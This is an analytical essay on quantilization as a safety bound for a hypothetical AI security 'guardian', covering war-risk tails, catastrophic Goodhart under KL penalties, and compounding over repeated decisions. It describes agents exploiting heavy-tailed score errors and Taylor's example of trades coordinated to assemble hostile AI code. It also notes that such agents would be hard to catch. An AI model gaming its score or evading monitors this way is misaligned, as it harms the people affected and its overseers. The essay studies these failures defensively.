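At q = 0.01, the expected harm from one decision by the quantilizer is no more than the expected harm from a hundred decisions by officials. A government that accepts the risk of its officials making a hundred such decisions should, on this measure, accept the risk of the quantilizer making one. It doesn't need to agree on whether the average war kills half a million people or five million.

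Designers can also use the comparison to decide whether a particular action is worthwhile, provided that the harm and the benefit are of the same kind. At the earlier rate of one war in 2,200 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 starts a war at most 4.5% of the time. If its actions also lower the chance of some other war, and the sizes of both wars follow the same distribution, the average size cancels out of the comparison. If war is the only harm, the guardian does more good than harm whenever it lowers the chance of the other war by more than 4.5 percentage points. That is a demanding standard for a single action, but designers can check it without knowing the average size of a war.

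The cancellation fails when the threat has a different tail from the response. For example, a guardian might risk a war to stop the release of an engineered virus. The harm from the virus could have a higher ceiling than the harm from the war, which would favour acting, or the designers could be overestimating the threat. The designers would need to estimate the average harm from each, and both estimates would depend on the ceiling and curve they chose.

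The relative claim also assumes that the guardian and the officials have the same ceiling. A guardian might escape the shortages that stop some human wars from growing. If its ceiling were ten times as high, its mean under Clauset's curve would be about three times as high, and the limit at q = 0.01 would be about 300 times the officials' expected harm. We can't tell from the historical record whether the guardian's ceiling is that much higher.

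Even where the comparison is exact, 100 times the human risk may be too much. If each action by officials has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a war that destroys civilization, they are already taking a large risk. A quantilizer limited to 100 times that risk has up to a one in 1,000 chance per action. The multiple helps people compare the quantilizer with the officials, but they still have to decide whether the officials' own risk is tolerable.

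## What choosing the top actions does to rare disasters

Even if the designers know C exactly, it doesn't tell them whether the harm will be spread evenly across actions or concentrated in a rare disaster. In the thousand-action example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks the war in its top 1% has an expected death toll of up to 100,009. Nine times out of ten it kills ten people, and the other time it kills a million. Officials who killed about 1,001 people with every action would have the same C and the same bound, but a quantilizer that learned from them would kill about 1,001 people each time, whatever its q.

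### The chance of a single disaster

Let p be the chance that one action by the officials leads to a particular kind of disaster, and h(i) the chance that action i leads to it. Then p is b(1)h(1) + b(2)h(2) + …, and since s(i) is at most b(i)/q,

chance under the quantilizer = s(1)h(1) + s(2)h(2) + … ≤ p/q

This covers disasters that follow an action only through bad luck, such as sanctions escalating into a war, as long as the agent's sanctions are no more likely to escalate than the officials'.

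When q is no larger than p, the limit p/q is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability of disaster. That is why the agent in the thousand-action example could start the war with certainty at q = 0.001.

The next table applies the limit to the illustrative rates from earlier, which combine Clauset's curve with one interstate war per 2,200 security actions.

| Event | Officials | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = 0.001 |
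|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any interstate war | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 2.2 |
| More than 100,000 battle deaths | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 17 |
| More than 1 million | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 57 |
| More than 10 million | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 190 |

Designers who will accept a chance of disaster of at most r need q to be at least p/r. Accepting a one in 1,000 chance of a war with more than ten million battle deaths allows a q as low as about 0.005. Accepting only one in 100,000, which is still about twice the officials' own risk, requires a q of at least 0.53, so the agent would pick from the top 53% of human practice and hardly be selecting at all.

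This calculation uses the frequency of such wars, not their average size, so the argument over the ceiling on harm doesn't affect it. If designers know only C, they can conclude only that the chance of more than x deaths is at most C/(qx). For 500,000 deaths in the thousand-action example, this weaker limit is 20%, while the true maximum is 10%.

For a disaster that hasn't happened yet, the limit on the quantilizer's chance of causing it depends on the length of the record. N recorded actions without the disaster rule out only rates above about 3/N, so the quantilizer's chance could be as high as about 3/(Nq). Getting that down to one in 1,000 at q = 0.01 would take about 300,000 disaster-free actions, and each tenfold cut in q multiplies that number by ten.

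### The worst possible ranking

The cost bound holds for every possible cost function. Designers who know how the harm from officials' actions is distributed can calculate the most harm that any ranking could cause.

An agent under the probability cap does the most harm by giving the most harmful action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next most harmful, and so on until the probabilities total 1. A quantilizer would do this if its stated utility happened to rank more harmful actions higher. Its expected harm would then be the *worst-fraction average*, the average harm over the most harmful fraction q of the officials' actions.

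In finance this quantity is called expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) expresses it as the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the original probabilities without raising any of them by more than a factor of 1/q. This limit is the same as the probability cap. The paper's framework requires a finite variance, but the argument here needs only a finite average.

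Value-at-risk, an older measure from banking, is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed with a probability of at most q. In the thousand-action example, value-at-risk at q = 0.01 is ten deaths, because only the war kills more than ten people and the officials start it less than 1% of the time. It would still be ten if the war killed a billion people. The worst-fraction average is 100,009 deaths, and it grows linearly with the war's death toll.

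Rockafellar also gives a formula that shows how the worst-fraction average relates to C/q. For any threshold t of zero or more,

worst-fraction average ≤ t + (average of max(0, cost − t)) / q

The inequality holds because each cost can be split into the part up to t and the excess above it. The first part adds at most t to the agent's average, and the excess is never negative, so the ordinary bound applies to it. Setting t = 0 gives C/q. The value-at-risk always minimizes the right-hand side, and at that minimum the inequality becomes an equality. In the example, t = 10 gives 10 + 999.99/0.01, or 100,009.

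If costs follow an exponential distribution with average C, the chance that an action's cost exceeds x is e^(−x/C). The costliest 1% of actions are those above C × ln(100), or about 4.6C. An exponential curve has the same shape from any starting point, so these actions exceed that threshold by C on average, and the worst-fraction average is about 5.6C.

If harms follow a power law with minimum m and tail index a, the most harmful fraction q of actions are those with harm above m × q^(−1/a). Harms above that threshold also follow a power law, with the same tail index and the threshold as its minimum. The average of a power law is proportional to its minimum, so selecting the most harmful fraction q of actions multiplies the average harm by q^(−1/a).

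| Distribution of harm | Multiplier on C, q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 8.1 | 66 | 534 |
| Limit for any distribution (1/q) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With a light tail, the bound greatly overstates the danger. Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the exponential worst case only from 3.3C to 7.9C. The worst case for the power law with a = 2 is slightly lower than the exponential's at q = 0.1 but four times higher at q = 0.001, so a designer who tested only mild selection might not notice the heavy tail.

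When the tail index a is 1.1, the worst 1% of actions cause 66% of the harm. As a approaches 1, the selected share q causes nearly all the harm and the multiplier approaches 1/q. For interstate wars, where Clauset's index is below 1, the multiplier depends on the ceiling assumed for deaths in a single war. With a ceiling of 8.2 billion deaths, the deadliest 1% of wars on his fitted curve account for about 92% of the average death toll, so the multiplier is about 92. With a ceiling of 82 million, it is about 55.

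These multipliers assume that every action does some harm, but most security work does none. Harmless actions push the worst case closer to the bound. If one action in 2,200 leads to a war and the rest do no harm, the costliest 1% of actions includes all the wars, so the multiplier at q = 0.01 is exactly 100, even if the sizes of wars follow an exponential curve. The shape of the tail matters only when q is smaller than the proportion of actions that do harm. If 10% of actions are harmful and q = 0.01, the multiplier is 33 for exponential harm and 46 for a power law with a = 1.5. For anything as rare as war, the worst case for a guardian with a q of about 0.01 would be at or near the bound, whatever the shape of the tail.

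The agent's expected harm is limited at very small q because the size of a war is hard to predict. The worst ranking puts the actions with the highest c(i) first, and c(i) is the expected harm of action i before anyone knows how it will turn out. If officials couldn't tell in advance which wars would grow, all the wars they might start would have about the same expected harm. The worst ranking could then make war certain but couldn't pick out the wars that kill tens of millions. At one war per 2,200 actions, the agent's expected harm would stop rising at 2,200 times C, however small q became. Officials do know something about the likely scale, since a war against a nuclear power has a higher expected harm than one against a small neighbour, so the true limit is higher.

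### Where harmful actions fall in the ranking

A guardian would rank actions by predicted threat reduction. If that ranking is unrelated to harm, the expected cost is C, the same as the officials'. But in the thousand-action example, the risk of war depends on which ranking the designers pick. There is a 1% chance that the war is among the ten highest-ranked actions, in which case a quantilizer with q = 0.01 starts it one time in ten. Otherwise, it never starts the war.

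Choosing the top actions does more harm if effective actions also tend to be harmful. Another example has 1,000 equally likely actions against an armed group, with the stated utility measured in lives saved. One drastic action scores 500, 20 careful operations score 400 each, and 979 routine measures score 5 each. Only the drastic action kills anybody. The last two columns give the expected deaths if that action is an assault that kills 1,000 bystanders or a war that kills 1,000,000 people.

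| q | Average lives saved | Expected deaths, assault | Expected deaths, war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 405 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For the assault, a q of about 0.02 works well. A larger q fills the selected share with routine measures that achieve little, while at the smallest q the quantilizer launches the assault every time and kills twice as many people as it saves. For the war, no q in the table is acceptable. Even copying the officials kills far more people than it saves, and shrinking q makes this worse. Choosing at random among one bad action and 19 good ones divides the bad action's expected harm by 20, which is enough if the action would kill a thousand people but far too little if it would kill a million.

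An agent that picked from all actions scoring within 10% of the best one, instead of from a fixed share of the officials' practice, would be even more dangerous. That rule doesn't cap any action's probability, and only the drastic action scores above 450 here, so the agent would always take it. If the 20 careful operations didn't exist, killing would be the only way to get a high score, and no choice of q could separate the two. The stated utility would then be at fault, and the designers would have to replace it.

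Studies of counterinsurgency have reached opposite conclusions about whether severe measures reduce threats. Jason Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, contrary to the common view that indiscriminate violence recruits insurgents. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tracked control of individual hamlets and found that bombing civilians shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

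A scoring model trained on Lyall's village data would rank the shelling of villages fairly high. A model trained on the Vietnamese hamlet data would rank bombing near the bottom. The quantilizer would then avoid bombing more reliably than the officials did, because it never takes an action outside its selected share. Accurate evidence that a harsh measure fails therefore protects people even if the stated utility gives no weight to their lives, while evidence that it works puts them at greater risk.

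But the agent acts on the predicted effect, and officials often predict wrongly. American commanders bombed South Vietnamese hamlets for years, presumably because they expected it to help. A model trained to predict threat reduction from their wartime assessments would rank bombing high, and an agent following that ranking would kill civilians and strengthen the insurgents.

Prediction errors favour drastic measures even when the estimates are unbiased, because drastic measures have few precedents. Suppose no security action has any real effect on the threat. Officials have used routine measures often, so the errors in their estimated effects have a standard deviation of only one point. Drastic measures have a twenty-fifth as many precedents, so the standard deviation of their errors is five points. If one action in 1,000 is drastic and the errors follow a bell curve, about 3% of the top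 1% of actions by estimated effect will be drastic. The agent would then take drastic measures about 30 times as often as the officials do, without any evidence that they work, and this would be within the cap of 100 times.

### When the score has heavy-tailed errors

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that later became part of a research paper, models this kind of error in general. The score U is the sum of the true value V and an independent error X. The agent selects actions that score above some threshold, and the post analyzes how much true value the agent gets as the threshold rises.

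The danger appears even in a simple case where the true values of actions follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The score is exactly right for 999 actions in 1,000 and enormously overrates the remaining one, whatever its true value.

| q | Average true value, accurate score | Average true value, some actions overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
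| 0.002 | 3.17 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0 |

Mild selection works almost as well as it would with a perfect score. At q = 0.002 half of the selected actions are overrated, and at q = 0.001 all of them are. The overrated actions have average true value, so at q = 0.001 the agent does no better than the officials.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error has a heavy tail in a slightly stronger sense than usual, meaning that when two independent errors add up to something enormous, one of them is almost always responsible on its own. They also assume that the tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by a factor that grows faster than the threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions then falls back to the average for all actions. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

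The error's tail matters because it determines the most likely way to get a high score. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of values above four standard deviations are also above five, so a high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. If the error has a heavy tail, an enormous error is not much rarer than a large one, and a very high score nearly always comes from an enormous error and an ordinary true value. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected actions rises without limit as selection gets stricter.

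### Why a KL limit doesn't help

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. A rare disaster can become millions of times more likely with little increase in the KL divergence, as in the earlier one-in-a-billion example.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite average, there are new distributions with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. They construct one by raising the combined probability of all outcomes above some size t to c/t, for a constant c. These outcomes all exceed t, so the average rises by about c or more. As t grows, the extra probability becomes so small that the KL divergence approaches zero.

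Their paper applies this to the score, but we can also apply it to harm. Suppose harm follows a power law with a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, so its average is 3. With c = 100, the construction raises the average to about 303 in every row of this table. The χ² column uses the measure from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, and the last column gives the largest factor by which any outcome becomes more likely.

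| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 times |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10 | 100,000 times |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 million times |

Expected harm is a hundred times the original in each case, while the KL divergence becomes too small to measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise expected harm at most 21.5-fold, to about 65, because its cap rules out the increases in the last column.

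Rockafellar's framework leads to the same conclusion. Over all reweightings, the largest possible value of the average loss minus the KL divergence is ln(E[e^X]), where X is the loss. This is infinite when the loss is heavy-tailed and has no upper limit.

Such an agent would also be hard to catch, because it behaves like the trusted source nearly all the time and very occasionally does something with an extreme score. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the argument on a discussion forum, replied that these extreme scores would have to come up during training, where they would be easy to spot as outliers. The post first said that telling such an agent from the trusted source could be impossible, and later changed this to "difficult". The reader's reply is reasonable when the score is the outlier, but looking for outlying scores wouldn't catch a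 war that does extreme harm and gets an ordinary score.

When a quantity is light-tailed, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting the KL also limits the quantity's average, and that the change in the average shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the agent's true value indefinitely.

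If the score runs from 0 to S, a KL penalty can also cap how much more likely any action becomes. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each action's original probability by something proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the action's score, so no action becomes more than e^(S/β) times as likely. When S/β is 4.6, the cap is about 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But halving β squares the cap, to about 10,000, and the cap may not hold for an imperfectly trained agent.

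### Do real scores have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. The researchers used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts each had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

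Random samples reveal little about extremes, so the paper also reports an automated search for token strings with unusually high scores. The best string scored 2.24, while the chatbot's average was 0.33. A policy that printed this string 1% of the time would have a very large KL divergence from the chatbot, about 13, and would raise the average score by about 0.02. (The paper gives 0.026, but its own figures imply 0.019.) Ordinary selection of high-scoring answers would raise the average much more at the same KL divergence. Extreme errors in these models are therefore too small and too improbable for the trick in the table to work.

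The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. The forum post predicts that heavy tails will be much more likely when the score depends on real-world outcomes. Limiting the score can remove heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can be a mistake when the true value has a heavy tail too. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped profit score can get the same score for a large loss as for an enormous one.

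Testing the score for outliers would also miss the main danger of a guardian. Kwa and colleagues infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores. They note that the inference fails if the error and the true value both have heavy tails that cancel out in the score. They consider this unusual, but it would be normal for a guardian. If the guardian scores a war as saving 500 lives and the war kills a million people, the true value is about −1,000,000 and the error is about +1,000,000. Designers could examine every score the guardian has given without finding an outlier, even though the errors have the same tail as the death tolls of wars.

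### Errors that aren't independent

The independence assumption drew the most criticism. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called it implausible because a proxy usually works in the domain that motivated it and fails elsewhere. For example, smiling faces are good evidence of happy people, but not in a world filled with models of smiling faces. Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up no better off than before is hardly a disaster. The reply was that the name echoes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model completely loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that independent errors cannot push the result below the starting point.

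In security the errors would be far from independent. The score overrates the deadliest actions most, so selecting them makes the guardian do much worse than the officials' average. The probability cap still limits this shortfall to at most C/q.

Hard selection can also fail when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows a bell curve. The score is perfect for actions of unusually high or low value, but for ordinary actions the error follows a wider bell curve with an average of zero. Selecting hard on this score gives no gain, because only the ordinary actions have errors large enough to reach the highest scores. The same selection would succeed if every action had the wider error. They use this kind of dependence to explain why, in an earlier experiment by other researchers, hard optimization against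 small reward models made answers worse, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues measured had light tails.

The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier doesn't assume independence. Based on it, they recommend penalizing χ², which is the average factor by which the agent's choices have become more likely, minus one. χ² grows in proportion to that factor, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. A later commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* welcomed the result, saying that χ² works where KL doesn't, but added that the method is still restrictive and probably useful only if the trusted source is already capable.

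The chatbot experiment only weakly supports choosing χ² over KL. The median true score was 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.37 for the original chatbot, while training without any penalty reduced it to 9.16. Using a penalty made a large difference, but the gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between training runs with KL.

χ² also has a limitation when harm is heavy-tailed, because the theorem requires a finite standard deviation. In the table above, with an index of 1.5, χ² fell from 100 to 1 while expected harm stayed at 303. A larger t would bring χ² as close to zero as we like.

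## What happens when the guardian acts many times

The cost bound covers one decision, but a guardian would make thousands. In the 2015 post, Taylor worked out what happens to the bound when an agent makes two decisions.

### Two games

In each of two games, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that many points. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that plays the games separately names a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. Those numbers are 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so any pair of them is 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely. If only pairs with both numbers above 0.875 are costly, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the expected cost under the base distribution.

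The agent could instead treat the pair as one action and pick at random from the top 12.5% of pairs by total score, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Each of these pairs is 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is at most 8 times the base cost, whatever the cost function. The average total score is 1.67, which is lower than the 1.88 from separate play but higher than the 1 from the base distribution.

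Over n separate decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)^n times as likely. With ten decisions and q = 0.1, that is ten billion times as likely. The agent reaches this limit only if its ranking favours every step of a sequence that officials would almost never follow. A quantilizer that picks among whole sequences caps the multiplier at 1/q, however long the sequences are.

### When costs add up

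Separate quantilizing is much safer if the harm from a sequence is the sum of the harms from its decisions. Each decision then has an expected harm of at most C/q, so the expected harm from n decisions is at most nC/q. Officials who made n decisions would cause an expected harm of nC, so the bound is still 1/q times theirs.

In the thousand-action example, a hundred decisions by officials cause about 100,000 deaths on average, and a hundred decisions by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cause at most about 10 million on average. This 100-fold limit applies only when both make the same number of decisions. If the guardian made a thousand decisions in the time officials took to make ten, the limit on its expected total harm would be 10,000 times theirs.

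Taylor warned that assuming additive costs can be very dangerous. In Taylor's example, a trading program buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution chooses which by a coin toss. Unknown to the designers, another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the file as a program after a million trades. If the agent chooses its trades so that the file contains the code of a hostile AI, the other computer launches that AI.

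No single trade looks suspicious, since the base distribution would make it half the time. Under the additive assumption, this agent is at most twice as costly as the coin tosses. But if the code filled the whole file, the chance of producing it by coin tosses would be one in 2^1,000,000. Taylor added that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't lead to this outcome. An agent has to coordinate its trades to produce the code, and the additive assumption doesn't limit that coordination.

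A guardian could get a similar result without a hidden plan, because officials' decisions already build on one another. Suppose a confrontation with a rival state has six steps, starting with the expulsion of diplomats and ending with war. At each step, officials escalate 10% of the time and otherwise let the matter rest, so one confrontation in a million ends in war. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 whose stated utility rewards firmness escalates every time. It obeys the probability cap at each step, yet every confrontation ends in war.

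Designers who assessed each step separately would find that the first five kill nobody. Assigning the war's deaths to the sixth step doesn't solve the problem. Officials who had reached that step would go to war 10% of the time, so the cost bound for that decision allows the guardian to go to war with certainty. The bound is correct relative to officials at the sixth step, but they get there in only one confrontation in 100,000, while the guardian always does.

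Taylor left open whether some weaker condition on costs would allow independent quantilizing while forbidding anything like the trading agent.

### The chance of at least one disaster

Risk also accumulates across independent decisions. Suppose officials cause a disaster in one decision in 1,000 (p = 0.001), and the stated utility always ranks the disastrous action in the top tenth. At q = 0.1, the probability cap allows the guardian a 1% chance of disaster per decision. The chance of at least one disaster in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p/q)^n.

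| Decisions | Officials | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The quantilizer reaches any given level of risk about 1/q times as fast as the officials. At the earlier rate of one interstate war per 2,200 security actions, a guardian with q = 0.01 that always ranked war near the top would have an even chance of starting one within 15 actions. It would have an even chance of starting a war with more than ten million battle deaths within about 1,300 actions. At ten actions a day, the guardian would reach that point in a little over four months and the officials in 36 years.

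Whether or not the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is at most np/q. Designers who will accept a total risk of r therefore need q to be at least np/r. With 100 decisions and p = 0.001, they need a q of at least 0.5 to keep the total risk to at most 20%.

In practice, a guardian's errors would probably not be independent, because the same scoring model would rank its actions for every decision. In the thousand-action example, suppose the ranking is unrelated to harm and q = 0.01. If the designers draw a new ranking for each of 100 decisions, there is about a 9.5% chance of at least one war, and if a war occurs, it is usually the only one. If they draw one ranking and keep it, there is a 1% chance that the war is among the top ten, in which case the guardian starts about ten wars. The expected number of wars is 0.1 either way. One advantage of a persistent error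 is that a trial can reveal it. If the war is in the top ten, 30 simulated decisions have a 96% chance of including it at least once.

### Why heavy-tailed harms don't average out

People who run large operations often rely on averaging. An insurer can't predict whether one house will burn down, but the total for a million houses is steady from year to year. The formal basis for this is the central limit theorem, which implies that the total of many independent amounts follows a bell curve, and that its spread shrinks relative to its size as the number of amounts grows. Clusel and Bertin (2008) explain in *Global fluctuations in physical systems* that the standard theorem requires a finite variance. Without one, a few extremely large amounts dominate the total.

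The total of n draws from a power law with tail index a grows in proportion to n if a is between 1 and 2, even though the variance is infinite. If a is below 1, the total grows faster than n. Suppose there are n wars, each with a chance (m/x)^a of killing more than x people. We expect about one of them to kill more than x when n × (m/x)^a = 1, or x = m × n^(1/a). The death toll of the largest war therefore grows as n^(1/a). When a is below 1, the largest war accounts for much of the total, so the total grows at the same rate.

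| Number of wars multiplied by | Typical total, a above 1 | Typical total, a = 0.74 | Typical total, a = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2.6 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 22 times | 77 times |
| 100 | 100 times | 500 times | 5,900 times |

The two lower indices are González-Val's and Clauset's estimates for war. *Theory of Financial Risk* says that the largest value in a power-law sample is typically about 2^(1/a) times the second largest, which is 3.7 times at a = 0.53. The Second World War killed about twice as many soldiers as the First, a somewhat smaller ratio than the rule suggests, but one pair of wars is very little evidence.

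Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 fights 100 wars in the time officials would fight ten. On Clauset's curve, ten wars include about one with more than 540,000 battle deaths, and 100 wars include about one with more than 42 million. The expected total is ten times as large, as the cost bound allows, but the typical total is about 77 times as large. The officials' expected total includes rare histories with an enormous war. Officials usually avoid such a war, but the guardian probably won't, because it fights far more wars. A government that thinks it is accepting ten times the harm it is used to would therefore probably be accepting much more.

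*Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) proves a related result for any tail index below 2. If the total of many independent terms exceeds some very large amount, almost certainly exactly one term exceeds that amount by itself and the rest add up to comparatively little. This weakens the safeguard of shutting the guardian down when its cumulative harm reaches a limit. Under heavy tails, the total would usually stay well below a high limit until a single action pushed it far past.

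### Many small interventions

A guardian can reduce its risk by replacing one large intervention with many small ones when harms have light tails or follow a power law with a tail index above 1. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) shows that, in the power-law case, pooling independent losses makes the outcome less spread out.

If the index is 1 or less, the average of several independent power-law losses is instead more likely to exceed any given threshold than a single such loss, as *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore prefer the single loss, however much they dislike risk. According to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), a later result extends this to losses that follow different distributions.

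Suppose a government can fight either one war whose death toll follows Clauset's curve or ten smaller wars, each of which would kill a tenth as many people as a war drawn from the same curve. The single war has a 2.1% chance of killing more than ten million people. The ten smaller wars together will pass that total if any one of them corresponds to a full-sized war with more than 100 million deaths. Each has a 0.63% chance of doing so, which makes the combined chance about 6%, nearly three times the risk from the single war.

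A ceiling on harm makes the average finite, so a risk-averse person who compares expected utilities should then prefer to spread the risk. But *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that, at any fixed probability level, the single loss is still better if the ceiling is high enough. In the example above, a ceiling of 8.2 billion deaths per war makes almost no difference, since 100 million is far below it.

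*Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) gives a test for when a ceiling on each term starts to affect the total. The test multiplies the number of terms by the chance that an uncapped term would exceed the ceiling. While the result is close to zero, totals behave as if the tail had no limit. Once it is large, totals follow a bell curve and averages become reliable again.

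On Clauset's curve, about one war in 1,600 would exceed 8.2 billion deaths, so the number of wars times the chance of one that large reaches 1 after about 1,600 wars. At the average of 5.6 million deaths per war calculated earlier, those wars would kill about nine billion people, more than are alive. With a ceiling of 82 million, the product reaches 1 after about 140 wars and 92 million deaths. With either ceiling, the averaging begins only after total deaths exceed the most that a single war could cause, so a guardian can't rely on the law of averages for any harm with a tail this heavy.

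### One allowance for a whole policy

The direct remedy for dangerous combinations is to quantilize once, over complete policies, which are rules that determine what the agent does in every situation it might face. The designers would rank the policies that officials might follow, and the guardian would draw one from the top fraction q and keep to it. Every history is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be under the officials, so the expected total cost is at most 1/q times theirs, even if harm depends on how the decisions combine. In the escalation example, the chance of war would be at most ten in a million instead of 100%.

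Carey did this in the three simulated games by treating a player's policy for a whole game as a single action.

The drawback is that all the decisions share one limit. At q = 0.1, the guardian can make a whole sequence of actions at most ten times as likely as it would be under the officials. The guardian could use the full factor of ten on one decision and copy the officials on the rest. If it spread that factor evenly over 100 decisions, it could make each chosen action only about 2.3% more likely, since 1.023^100 is about 10.

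To see how much usefulness this gives up, suppose a guardian makes 100 unrelated decisions. In each, the officials' actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, except for a disastrous action that scores 1 and that they take 0.1% of the time.

| | Average score per decision | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 0.50 | 9.5% |
| Quantilizing each decision, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 63% |
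| Quantilizing the whole policy, q = 0.1 | 0.55 | 13% |

The whole-policy quantilizer is much safer here because one high score barely affects a total of 100 scores, so disastrous policies are only slightly overrepresented in the top tenth. For the same reason, it achieves little more than the officials do. Cutting q to 0.001 would raise its average score only to about 0.60.

The 13% is also not a guarantee. Suppose a disaster scores so highly that every policy containing one outranks every policy without one. These policies make up 9.5% of the officials' distribution and fill nearly all of the top 10%, so the chance of a disaster is about 95%, compared with 63% for separate decisions. The expected number of disasters is one in both cases, and the separate quantilizer has the lower chance only because its disasters sometimes fall in the same history. Whole-policy quantilizing protects against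 harmful combinations of decisions, but it gives no better limit on the harm a single decision can cause.

It also needs records of whole policies. Even Carey's simple games took hundreds or thousands of recordings each. If designers counted each government's conduct over a decade as one recording, the two centuries since 1823 would supply at most about 4,000, because there are about 200 states today and there used to be fewer. The top 1% would be at most 40 recordings. Many would have scored well by luck, and hardly any would come from a world like the one in which a guardian would operate.

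### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, developed *quantilal control*, a version of quantilization for agents that act repeatedly. It applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities for the next state. Each state has a known reward, and later rewards may count for less.

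Kosoy assumes that each state also has an unknown penalty, which is never negative and adds up over time in the same way as the reward. The designers know only a limit on the average penalty under a reference policy, such as that of the officials. The agent then chooses the policy with the best result under the worst penalties that limit allows.

Kosoy shows that this guaranteed result has a simple form. Let v(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later periods counting for less if the designers discount them, and let b(s) be the officials' share. The worst penalties all fall on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the officials, so the agent maximizes

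average reward − η × (largest value of v(s)/b(s) in any state)

The number η sets the weight of the possible penalty relative to the reward, and a larger η keeps the agent's behavior closer to the officials'. If the agent could divide its time among the states in any way, this would be ordinary quantilization, with the officials' division of time as the base distribution.

The formula handles the escalation example. A guardian that climbed to the last step in every confrontation would reach the state just before war 100,000 times as often as the officials, so the formula would penalize it heavily. The guardian could still choose much better actions than the officials wherever those actions led to states that the officials often reach. Quantilizing whole policies doesn't allow this, because it penalizes every unusual choice, including harmless ones.

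Kosoy also proved that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Her first method was approximate, but *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an exact one based on linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make these shares consistent with how the world moves between states, and keep the agent out of any state that the officials would never reach. One further constraint for each state ensures that the guaranteed result allows for the worst penalty in that state. The policy then takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the agent's time there.

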